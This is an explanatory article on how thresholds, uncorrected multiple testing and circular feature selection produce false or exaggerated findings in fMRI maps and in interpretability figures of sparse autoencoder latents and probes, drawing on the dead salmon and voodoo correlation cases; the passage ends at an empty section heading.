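# How thresholding and display choices in activation visualizations create false interpretability findings

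## From activations to a figure: the choices on the way

Activation visualizations are pictures of the numbers inside an artificial neural network while it processes an input. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these pictures to look for structure and to show others what they found. Even a small language model produces far more numbers than fit on a page, so every picture shows a selection. Some ways of selecting produce patterns that aren't in the network, or make a faint pattern look strong. Neuroscientists had this problem earlier with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistakes and use several of the same remedies.

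*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into components, proposing what each component does, and testing the proposal. Most published pictures illustrate a proposal, but readers easily mistake them for a test of it.

### What researchers measure and draw

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers, which are successive stages of processing. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, has 26 layers and 239,616 neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Its input text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token produces a new set of activations. The simplest figure is a grid with tokens along one side, units along the other, and darker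 squares for larger activations.

Such grids are hard to read, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that takes the list of activations x from one layer and rewrites it as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction learned by the SAE, each z is the strength of that direction for the current token, and b is a constant offset. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Other versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths. The learned directions, which are the entries in the SAE's dictionary, are called latents. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection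 of SAEs for Google's models, uses that word to distinguish the learned entries from the concepts that the model is supposed to hold. The distinction matters because readers can easily mistake a latent for a concept when they see it in a figure, and the figure usually makes this more likely.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a page for latent 728 in layer 6 of Gemma-2B, an older Google model. The latent is one of 16,384 in its dictionary, and the page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about three million tokens. Visitors come away with a one-line label, written by a language model, that begins "references to measurements or quantities".

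With a probe, the researcher instead starts with a property and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict it from the activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes one probe that predicts whether a film review is favourable and another that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The usual figure is a curve showing the probe's accuracy at each layer.

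Attribution maps score each pixel or word for its influence on the output and display the scores as a heat map over the original input. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognize a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A good attribution map for such a model would highlight the fingers.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out some behaviour, and its figure is a diagram of boxes and arrows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If B is switched off, the output still equals X, so a diagram running from X through A to the output reproduces the behaviour perfectly, as does one running through B. A reader who sees only one of these diagrams cannot tell that the other exists.

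### How an fMRI map comes about

An fMRI scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and measures the signal in each while a volunteer alternates between tasks. *The coordinate-based meta-analysis of neuroimaging data* (2016) gives typical figures of one measurement every two seconds for 6 to 12 minutes, and between 40,000 and more than 100,000 voxels in the brain. Analysts align the images, usually blur them a little so that neighbouring voxels share their signal, and then fit a separate statistical model at every voxel. Each model produces a statistic for how much the signal differed between the tasks relative to the noise. Software then colours the voxels whose statistic passes a cutoff. According to *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* (2009), this implies that the task activated those voxels. The grey anatomy under the colours comes from a separate scan, so it would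 look just as sharp if the colours were noise.

*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how a cutoff can change the apparent result of a brain imaging study. Its example is one horizontal slice from a study in which volunteers performed the Flanker task, responding to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignoring its neighbours. The cutoff keeps a voxel only if its p-value is below 0.001 and it belongs to a cluster of at least 40 such voxels. One cluster survives, in a groove of the right parietal lobe, so the response seems strictly one-sided. The paper calls this opaque thresholding, because everything below the cutoff disappears. Transparent thresholding outlines the surviving cluster and lets weaker voxels fade gradually. Drawn this way, the same slice shows a similar but weaker response in the matching place on the left, along with much other faint colour. Some of that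 colour may well be noise, but a reader who sees only the opaque version cannot judge. Taylor and colleagues therefore count drawing a figure as a step of the analysis.

### The steps in common

Brain maps and pictures of latents pass through much the same stages, though not always in the same order.

| Step | fMRI map | Figure of SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | One statistic per voxel | One activation per latent per token |
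| Filter | Discard voxels outside the brain, blur the rest | Discard latents that almost never fire |
| Choose a location | Pick the slice to print | Pick the layer, then the latents |
| Apply a cutoff | Hide weak voxels and small clusters | Keep only the texts with the strongest activations |
| Scale | Tie the colours to a range of statistics | Tie the shading to a range of activations |
| Display | Lay colours over an anatomical scan | List excerpts with shaded words |
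| Describe | Name a region and a mental function | Name a concept |

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report enough detail to follow one figure through these stages. Following earlier work, they mainly used layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, and they repeated their main measurements on layer 19. At layer 12, each token has 2,304 activations, and their dictionary has 32 times as many latents, or 73,728.

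For any one token, about 160 of those latents are active and the SAE sets the others to zero, so a cutoff has removed 99.8% of the entries before anything is plotted. The team next discarded latents that fire less than once in a million tokens (about 0.1% of a fully trained dictionary) and drew 200 of the remainder at random. Random sampling was the careful choice because it lets the 200 represent the rest. For each latent, they collected up to 15 texts in which it fired most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a short description of what those texts had in common. Another instance of the same model then received the description and 100 more texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. Its accuracy is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

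The figure of example texts shows three latents, one per row. Korznikov and colleagues looked for them among the best-scoring latents, as most people would. Three out of the 73,728 latents in a single layer is about one in 25,000, and ten rows would still show only about one in 7,000. The dictionaries in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* are smaller, with 16,384 latents each, but total 425,984 latents over the model's 26 layers. Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2, with over 30 million latents in all, many of which probably overlap.

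How to scale the shading is another choice. If the darkest colour stands for each latent's own maximum, a latent that peaks at 2 looks as vivid as one that peaks at 50, and readers need a printed scale to see the difference.

The three rows look convincing because their texts are coherent, their labels sensible and their scores high. All three come from SAEs whose training the team had deliberately restricted. In two rows, the dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting values. In the other, random numbers that training could not change determined which texts would activate the latent. One label from these SAEs, "terms related to measurements and quantities", would also fit the Neuronpedia latent.

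### Chance, size and the randomized network

Suppose a researcher wants to find latents that track whether a film review is favourable, and compares how often each latent fires on favourable and unfavourable reviews.

The null hypothesis is that the latent fires equally often on both kinds of review. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.001 means that such a difference would turn up by luck alone once in a thousand repetitions. People often misread it as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the null hypothesis is true.

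The effect size is the difference itself. If the latent fires on 30% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, the effect size is 20 percentage points. A p-value depends on both the effect size and the amount of data. A coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time in a million tosses has a p-value far below one in a billion, but an effect size of only half a percentage point. Interpretability researchers can generate data almost without limit, so they may get a tiny p-value even when the effect is very small.

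When there are many tests, the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. For 100 independent tests at the 5% level with no real effects, it is 99.4%. The combined cutoff in Taylor and colleagues' slice keeps it at 5%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. A researcher who keeps it at 5% and finds 200 latents should expect about ten to be spurious. Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient and suits exploratory work where somebody will check the results afterwards.

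These checks all compare a result with chance, which is often too weak a baseline for a neural network, because even a network with random weights passes on information about its input. The words "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations after several layers of random weights, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A stricter test is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but with random numbers in place of some or all of the learned weights. If the picture looks much the same, it is not evidence of anything the original network learned.

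*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test. The researcher runs the analysis on B randomized networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, adds 1 to the count and divides by B + 1. The result is a p-value for the null hypothesis that a random network would score just as well. If none of 20 randomized networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The comparison matters because SAEs often get similar scores on trained and random networks, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

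### Three ways a picture can mislead

The latents shown in a figure may have passed the cutoff by chance. Suppose that none of the 73,728 latents is related to the sentiment of film reviews. A cutoff of p < 0.001 would still select about 74 of them, far more than a figure needs. On a new set of reviews, most of those 74 would fail the cutoff and others would pass it. An fMRI scan of a dead salmon produced coloured voxels in the same way.

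A picture may also exaggerate a real effect. Say a latent fires on 12% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. A bar chart whose axis starts at 9% makes one bar three times as tall as the other. A list of the fifteen texts that activate the latent most strongly might contain only favourable reviews, which would make it look like a near-perfect detector. Picking a latent for its large difference and then reporting that difference from the same data inflates the number itself. Statisticians call this circular analysis. In new data, the effect would have the same direction but be smaller.

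A figure can also show a real pattern that its caption describes incorrectly. Before its first layer runs, a language model looks up a stored list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. From these embeddings alone, the place-name probe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accounts for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. This pattern would survive any correction for chance, but a figure captioned "the network's layers build a map of the world" would wrongly attribute to the layers geographic information that was already in their input. The latents from the handicapped SAEs are probably another example. They respond to measurements or kind words, more or less as labelled, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training the SAE had uncovered a unit in which the model itself computes.

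*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures more finely, into four kinds. Estimation error covers chance findings, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it covers wrong captions. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with components A and B. Exaggeration is not a separate category, perhaps because much of it is introduced when the figure is drawn, after the estimation is done.

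The distinction matters because a remedy for one error may not fix another. Stricter cutoffs remove chance findings, but they can make exaggeration worse because only the most extreme results pass. No cutoff can correct a wrong caption, and more data only makes the caption look better supported.

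## Colouring everything that passes an uncorrected cutoff

When a map colours every location whose p-value falls below a fixed cutoff, it colours more locations by chance as the number of tests grows, an effect best known from a demonstration that used a fish.

### The dead salmon

For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon. They gave it a task designed for human volunteers, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking which emotion each person was feeling. They showed four photographs over 10 seconds, followed by 12 seconds of rest, and repeated this cycle 12 times. The scan took just under six minutes and produced 140 images.

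The team then ran a standard analysis, with the usual blurring, and compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Two groups passed, one of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that a typical fMRI volume has 130,000 voxels, about 60,000 of them in the brain in a human scan. At p < 0.001, noise alone would push about 130 of the 130,000 past the cutoff, and blurring makes it more likely that some of them are neighbours. The team repeated the comparison twice, once holding the false discovery rate at 5% and once holding the family-wise error rate at 5%. Neither map showed any active voxels, even when the team relaxed the limits to 25%.

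People often misdescribe this study. It won a 2012 Ig Nobel Prize, a humorous award, for demonstrating that brain researchers "can see meaningful brain activity anywhere — even in a dead salmon", in the words of Improbable Research's *fMRI Brain Research* (2020). That is too broad, because the activity disappeared under corrections that every major software package already offered. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, some people cite the salmon as proof that fMRI is worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the coloured voxels as predictive of social emotions, but the salmon analysis compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another.

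The team also scanned only one fish, as Murphy (2009) pointed out in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, so we cannot tell from the study how often such clusters appear. They did not adjust for the resemblance between successive images, which may have made the p-values too small. Still, the study shows that an analysis with settings then in common use could colour a brain with no activity.

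### Correcting for the number of tests

The same arithmetic applies to sparse autoencoder latents. Suppose again that none of the 73,728 latents in Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary is related to sentiment. About 3,700 of them would still pass the conventional cutoff of 0.05 by chance. The ten best would typically have p-values below about 0.00014, which would look impressive to a reader who did not know how many latents the researcher had tested.

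The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable family-wise error rate by the number of tests, which here gives a cutoff of 0.05 / 73,728, or about 0.0000007. This works because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate tests, and 73,728 probabilities of 0.05 / 73,728 add up to 0.05. The limit holds whether or not the tests are related. A search through all 425,984 latents in the 26 dictionaries of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* would need a cutoff of about 0.00000012.

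Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a more lenient procedure in 1995, which controls the false discovery rate. It works as follows:

1. Choose the acceptable rate q, here 0.05.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give each p-value a limit equal to its rank times q / m. With ten tests, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on.
4. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
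5. Declare that result positive, along with every result above it.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Declared positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
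| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.050 | No | No |

The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so five results pass, including the fourth, even though it exceeds its own limit. Seven would pass without correction, and only two would pass with Bonferroni, whose cutoff here is 0.005.

A cutoff of 0.024 shows why this works. If all ten null hypotheses were true, we would expect 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 false positives. Five results pass at that cutoff, so the estimated share of false ones is at most 0.24 / 5, or 4.8%. At a cutoff of 0.048, seven results pass and the estimate rises to 0.48 / 7, or 6.9%, which is too high. The procedure picks the most lenient cutoff that keeps the estimate within 5%.

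The cutoff therefore adapts to the data. If 1,000 of the 73,728 latents pass, the cutoff is about 0.0007, a thousand times more lenient than Bonferroni. If no latent has a real effect, the procedure is about as strict as Bonferroni. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation. Other methods, such as adding decoy features called knockoffs, aim at the same error rate.

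The 5% is an average over the full list of positives. If a researcher finds 200 latents this way and shows only the five that make the best story in a figure, the share of false positives among those five could be much higher.

### A randomized language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a figure that recreates the salmon experiment with a neural network. The network has the architecture of the language model BERT, but all its weights are random. The team fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and, at each layer, averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then computed the principal components of these averages, the directions along which the sentences differ most.

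The figure is a grid of layers and components. A cell is coloured if its component correlates with the favourable or unfavourable label at p < 0.05. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 passes this cutoff, although it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in the labels. In a grid of, say, 12 layers by 20 components, chance alone would colour about 12 of the 240 cells. A Bonferroni correction for 240 tests would raise the required correlation to about 0.21.

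The team left out the correction so they could reproduce what an uncorrected analysis returns. They expect that these individually weak correlations would not survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

That is a reasonable expectation for 300 sentences, but it might fail for 30,000. Random networks still pass on information about their input, so some of the correlations may be real but very weak. With 300 sentences, a true correlation of 0.1 would miss the 0.05 cutoff more often than not. With 30,000, its p-value would be far below any Bonferroni cutoff a researcher is likely to use, and the cell would be coloured again. The team calls the grid the easy case. In harder cases, such as the accuracy of probes on randomized networks, the effect is clearly larger than chance, so correcting for chance doesn't remove it.

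### When neighbouring tests agree

Neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because the software blurs the images. This makes Bonferroni stricter than it needs to be, since 50,000 correlated voxels amount to fewer than 50,000 separate tests. Neuroimagers therefore often test whole clusters. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels past a cutoff than one. The analyst chooses a cluster-forming cutoff for single voxels, such as p < 0.01, and joins the neighbours that pass it. The software then works out how large a cluster could arise from noise and removes everything smaller.

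Correlated noise also forms clusters. If the correlation extends further than the software assumes, the noise will form larger clusters than expected, and these will pass the size test.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, measured how often this happens. They took resting scans of 396 healthy people and analysed them as if the people had been performing tasks, using made-up task schedules. They ran 1.92 million group analyses in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages. Since nobody had performed the tasks, every cluster they found was a false positive. At least one false positive should have appeared in 5% of the analyses, but with a cluster-forming cutoff of 0.01 the rate reached 60%. The rate was much lower with a cutoff of 0.001, and for tests of single voxels it mostly stayed at or below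 5%.

Eklund and colleagues also tried a popular rule of thumb that keeps any cluster of at least 80 cubic millimetres whose voxels all have p < 0.001. For four of the five software tools they tested, this rule gave at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses. The salmon's cluster was 81 cubic millimetres, so it would have narrowly met the rule.

They traced the problem mainly to the formula for the noise, in which correlation between voxels fades with distance much faster than it does in real scans. The false clusters appeared most often in the posterior cingulate, a grey matter region deep in the middle of the brain, and least often in the white matter. A cluster in a plausible place is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because noise also produces clusters more often in some plausible places.

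*Cluster failure* (2016), the published version of the study, covered 3 million analyses and caused an uproar. It reported error rates of up to 70% and said that the results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies. Thomas Nichols, one of its three authors, soon regretted the 40,000 figure. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on his NISOx blog, he estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the cutoff of 0.01.

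In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) replied that the method fails "when, and only when" the cluster-forming cutoff is too low. They argued that the formula for cluster size is an approximation that holds only for high thresholds, so its failure at 0.01 was unsurprising. They repeated one of the two-group comparisons at 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the cutoff is probably too lenient if clusters have more than one peak. Both work at the London centre that develops SPM, which uses 0.001 by default.

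In a letter to the journal, *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2017), Brown and Behrmann worried that the overstatements had damaged cognitive neuroscience. In a companion letter, Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, put most of the false-positive rates at 20% to 40% for a cutoff of 0.01 and at 5% to 15% for 0.001. They thought it was alarmist to highlight the maximum of 70%. Eklund and colleagues answered that this figure came from one combination of data and settings, and agreed that it had given too pessimistic a picture.

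Flandin and Friston seem right about the main cause, but "only when" is too strong. An error rate of 15% is three times the advertised rate. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, also tried more realistic imaginary tasks and still found inflated error rates at a cutoff of 0.001 in some data. Both sides recommend the stricter cutoff, so they disagree less in practice than it may seem.

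A permutation test avoids the formula. To compare two groups of volunteers, the computer shuffles who belongs to which group, redraws the map and records the largest cluster. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst keeps only the clusters in the original map that are larger than 95% of the recorded ones. Shuffling the group labels leaves each scan intact, including the correlation between its voxels. In Eklund and colleagues' two-group comparisons, this kept the error rate at about 5%. It was less reliable in single-group tests, where artifacts such as the signal from large veins could line up across volunteers.

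Neighbouring cells in grids of neural network activations are correlated too. In BERT and most other language models, each layer adds its result to its input, so the activations change gradually from layer to layer. If a component happens to correlate with sentiment in layer 5, a similar component will probably do so in layer 6. In the earlier grid of 12 layers by 20 components, with no real effects, about 12 coloured cells would be scattered across the grid if all the cells were independent. If each layer merely copied the one before, there would still be 12 on average, but they would form unbroken lines through all the layers. A single chance correlation would then look like a component that carries sentiment through the entire network.

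Adjacent tokens cause a similar problem because a language model's activations at one word depend on the surrounding words, so a latent may stay active for a whole phrase. Six shaded words in a row are then closer to one observation than to six. A permutation test also works here, provided the researcher shuffles the labels of whole texts. Shuffling single tokens would destroy the correlation between neighbours and make an ordinary run of shaded words look exceptional.

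### How many papers left out the correction

Bennett and colleagues surveyed fMRI papers published in five journals in 2008. Of the 490 papers, 143 (29%) had not corrected for multiple tests. The share that had corrected ranged from 60% to 75% across the journals. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had corrected.

Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 4.4% of 388 papers from 2017 reported uncorrected results. Of three earlier surveys that Yeung lists, one found no formal correction in 41% of 241 papers from 2007 to 2012, while the two that covered leading journals in 2010 and 2011 found 19% and 6%. Since these periods overlap, much of the difference must come from how the surveys chose their papers. The fairest comparison is probably between 41% and 4.4%, because both surveys used broad searches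 of the medical database PubMed. Even allowing for differences in method, this comparison suggests a large improvement.

Cluster tests did not show the same improvement. Of the 270 papers in Yeung's survey that tested clusters, 53% used a cutoff more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one. Among papers that used SPM, 71% met the 0.001 standard, compared with 23% for FSL, where the default was 0.01. Many researchers seem to have kept the software's default setting.

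An uncorrected map isn't necessarily wrong, because a strong effect may well survive a better analysis. Nichols estimated that about 13,000 fMRI papers made no correction, and advised readers to view them with a "particularly jaded eye" but not to discard them. Kessler and colleagues tested whether clusters would survive by reanalysing real task data with a permutation-based false discovery rate of 5%. Nearly all the clusters that had passed the standard test at a cluster-forming cutoff of 0.001 survived. At 0.01, only those with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 reliably survived. Eklund and colleagues cautioned that the 0.00001 limit may not apply to other studies, because it probably depends on the software, the blurring and the number of volunteers. Settling an individual case requires the full data or the complete statistical map, and few of the older studies made either available.

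### What a strict correction misses

The main objection to strict correction is that it hides real effects. Murphy noted in 2009 that correction was contentious among fMRI researchers for this reason. Taylor and colleagues compare the surviving clusters to the tip of an iceberg. Two studies of the same effect may show different clusters and appear to contradict each other. Taylor and colleagues also doubt that any part of the grey matter has a response of exactly zero. If they are right, a blank area shows only that the evidence was too weak to pass the cutoff.

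A Bonferroni correction can make a test much less likely to detect a real difference. If a latent fires on 30% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones, and a researcher tests it on 150 reviews of each kind, the test would detect the difference about 99% of the time at a cutoff of 0.05, but only about 25% of the time at the Bonferroni cutoff for 73,728 latents.

Returning to the uncorrected cutoff is still a poor solution. If 100 latents had real effects and all of them passed, about 3,700 false positives would pass too and make up 97% of the coloured latents. A fixed compromise such as p < 0.001 is not much better. Bennett and colleagues observed that researchers applied the same cutoffs to 15,000 voxels and to 45,000, and a single value cannot be right for both.

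They recommended less severe corrections instead, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They also accepted a lenient cutoff when a researcher uses half the data to choose a region and the other half to test it. Murphy reports that Bennett suggested printing the corrected and uncorrected results together. Transparent thresholding, which fades the weaker results without hiding them, does something similar in a single image.

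For neural networks, the best solution is often to use more data. With 500 reviews of each kind, the test would find the latent in this example more than 99% of the time, even at the Bonferroni cutoff. Scanning hundreds of extra volunteers would be expensive, but running a few hundred more reviews through a language model costs almost nothing. In very large samples, however, tiny differences also pass the cutoff, and a map that only marks which latents passed would colour them the same as large ones, so the colours should represent the size of the difference.

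## Choosing features and measuring them on the same data

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, exaggerates effects because features rank highly partly by luck, and measuring them on the same data includes that luck in their effects. Correcting for the number of tests changes which features pass but not their measured effects, so the exaggeration remains.

### The largest of 9,984 correlations

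The smaller of the two original BERT models has 768 activations per token in each of its 12 layers and another 768 in its embeddings, or 9,984 units. Suppose every unit is pure noise, and a researcher records them all for 300 sentences from film reviews and correlates each unit with the favourable or unfavourable label.

With 300 sentences, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√299, or 0.058, so a single unit's correlation will usually fall between −0.11 and 0.11. The largest of 9,984 independent correlations, ignoring the sign, is on average about four standard deviations from zero, or 0.23. If only that unit had been tested, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.00006. On 300 new sentences, the unit's expected correlation is zero.

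A chart of the ten best units would look orderly, with correlations falling from about 0.23 to 0.19. Combining units produces even higher correlations. If the researcher flips the sign of the negatively correlated units and averages all ten, the average correlates with the labels at about 0.55. Averaging the best hundred units raises this to about 0.86, because the noise that happens to match the labels adds up while the rest cancels out. These correlations would also fall to around zero on new sentences. Units in a real network resemble one another, so the largest chance correlation would be somewhat smaller than 0.23, though the researcher could not easily say by how much.

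Choosing and measuring units on the same data also exaggerates real effects. For example, a unit might have a true correlation of 0.15 with the label. With 300 sentences, the Bonferroni cutoff for 9,984 tests is a correlation of about 0.26, so this unit passes only if sampling error adds at least 0.11, which happens about one time in 40. If it does pass, the corrected figure shows a correlation at least 1.7 times the true one. With 3,000 sentences, the cutoff drops to about 0.08, so nearly every such unit passes and the exaggeration almost disappears.

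### Double dipping in brain imaging

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked the 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 had too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because some main claims may not have depended on the biased number and some distortions may have been small.

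Their first demonstration used scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team tried to decode the type of judgement and the object's category from the pattern of activity. They first used all the scans to select the voxels that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then divided the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. It was more than 90% accurate at decoding both, compared with 50% for guessing.

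They got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. They had separated the test runs too late, after already using them to help choose the voxels. When they chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, so that effect had been an artifact of the circular analysis. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

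In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for multiple comparisons to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, and then used the same data to test whether it responded more to A than to B. At the 5% level, 20 of 100 simulations gave a false positive. The region they found was real, but the voxels selected at its edge included some where noise had raised the response to A. They call circularity "the error that beautifies results" and suspect that journals reward it for that reason.

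### Voodoo correlations

The best-known case concerns correlations between brain activity and personality. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues argued that many published correlations were too high to be possible. The paper had previously circulated as *Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience*.

Their suspicion came from a formula in the theory of psychological testing. Measurement error weakens an observed correlation:

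observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure's reliability is how closely its results match when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated it at no more than about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the true correlation between two such measures were perfect, the observed one should then be no more than about 0.75. Yet in a 2003 study of 13 people, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and distress at being left out of a game.

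Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this type and asked the authors how they had calculated them. Of the 53 who answered, 28 described a circular method. They had correlated the personality measure with every voxel, kept the voxels that passed a cutoff, and reported the average or highest correlation among those. To show the effect of this method, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of noise. The selected voxels gave very high correlations and convincing scatter plots.

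Circular selection can also create a difference between groups. In a 2006 study of jealousy, Takahashi and colleagues reported that activity in one region correlated with self-reported jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. A second region showed the reverse, 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. But they had picked the first region because of its correlation in men and the second because of its correlation in women, so only the two values near zero were unbiased.

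Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) that a whole-brain analysis is a valid single step that identifies where a reliable correlation exists. They said the reported correlations and scatter plots only described the voxels that had passed the threshold and were not meant as estimates of the true strength of the correlation.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues pointed out that no commentator denied that the correlations were inflated. They agreed that a properly corrected map can show that a correlation exists, but not that the published values were only descriptive. For example, a 2005 paper by Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute had said that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variation as a questionnaire did (74% against 16%), and the 74% came from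 a circular analysis.

In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict cutoffs. Vul and colleagues confirmed that, in their own survey, larger correlations came from smaller studies. The two explanations are compatible because selection favors correlations inflated by chance, and chance inflates them more in smaller samples, as with the unit whose true correlation was 0.15.

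By the time of the reply, Vul and colleagues knew of only one reanalysis. Poldrack and Mumford had remeasured a correlation of about 0.81 on separate data and obtained 0.56, which lowers the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. Nobody can calculate the inflation in the other cases without their data. More recently, *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits* reported evidence against any substantial link between neuroticism and several well-tested patterns of emotional brain activity.

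### The same error with latents and probes

An interpretability researcher makes the same error by ranking latents on how well they separate two sets of prompts and then plotting the top-ranked ones on those same prompts. Suppose a latent has nothing to do with sentiment and fires on only 8 reviews out of a set of 300, of which 150 are favourable. The chance that all 8 are favourable is about 1 in 280, so among 1,000 such latents, three or four would appear to detect only praise. A large dictionary contains many rarely active latents, so a search will find some that separate the prompts by luck.

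Quality scores, such as Korznikov and colleagues' auto-interpretability scores from 100 texts per latent, can also be circular when researchers use the same scores to select latents and to evaluate them. Suppose all 73,728 descriptions in their dictionary were useless, so every true score was 50%. About 2,100 latents would still score 60% or more by chance. A researcher who discarded the rest as uninterpretable could report an average score of 61% for the remaining latents, but they would average 50% on new texts.

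When the scores contain little noise, the average for the surviving latents may be accurate but still misleading. If researchers discard 90% of a dictionary, the claim that "latents are interpretable" applies only to the remaining 10%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat such selective reporting of accurate results as a separate problem, which more data will not fix.

Dividing features into groups can create a pattern too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons whose average activity does not change after some treatment. If the researcher divides them by their activity beforehand, those that started low seem to rise and those that started high seem to fall. The same could happen when a researcher measures latents on one set of prompts before fine-tuning a model and on another set afterwards. The most active latents in the first set were active partly because of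 which prompts happened to be in it, so they would probably be less active in the second set even if fine-tuning had done nothing.

Much selection happens before anyone calculates a p-value. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Notebooks and latent browsers make this easier. Choosing the best layer from a sweep, or fitting the axes of a two-dimensional map to separate two groups, is also selection.

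### Filters that ignore the label

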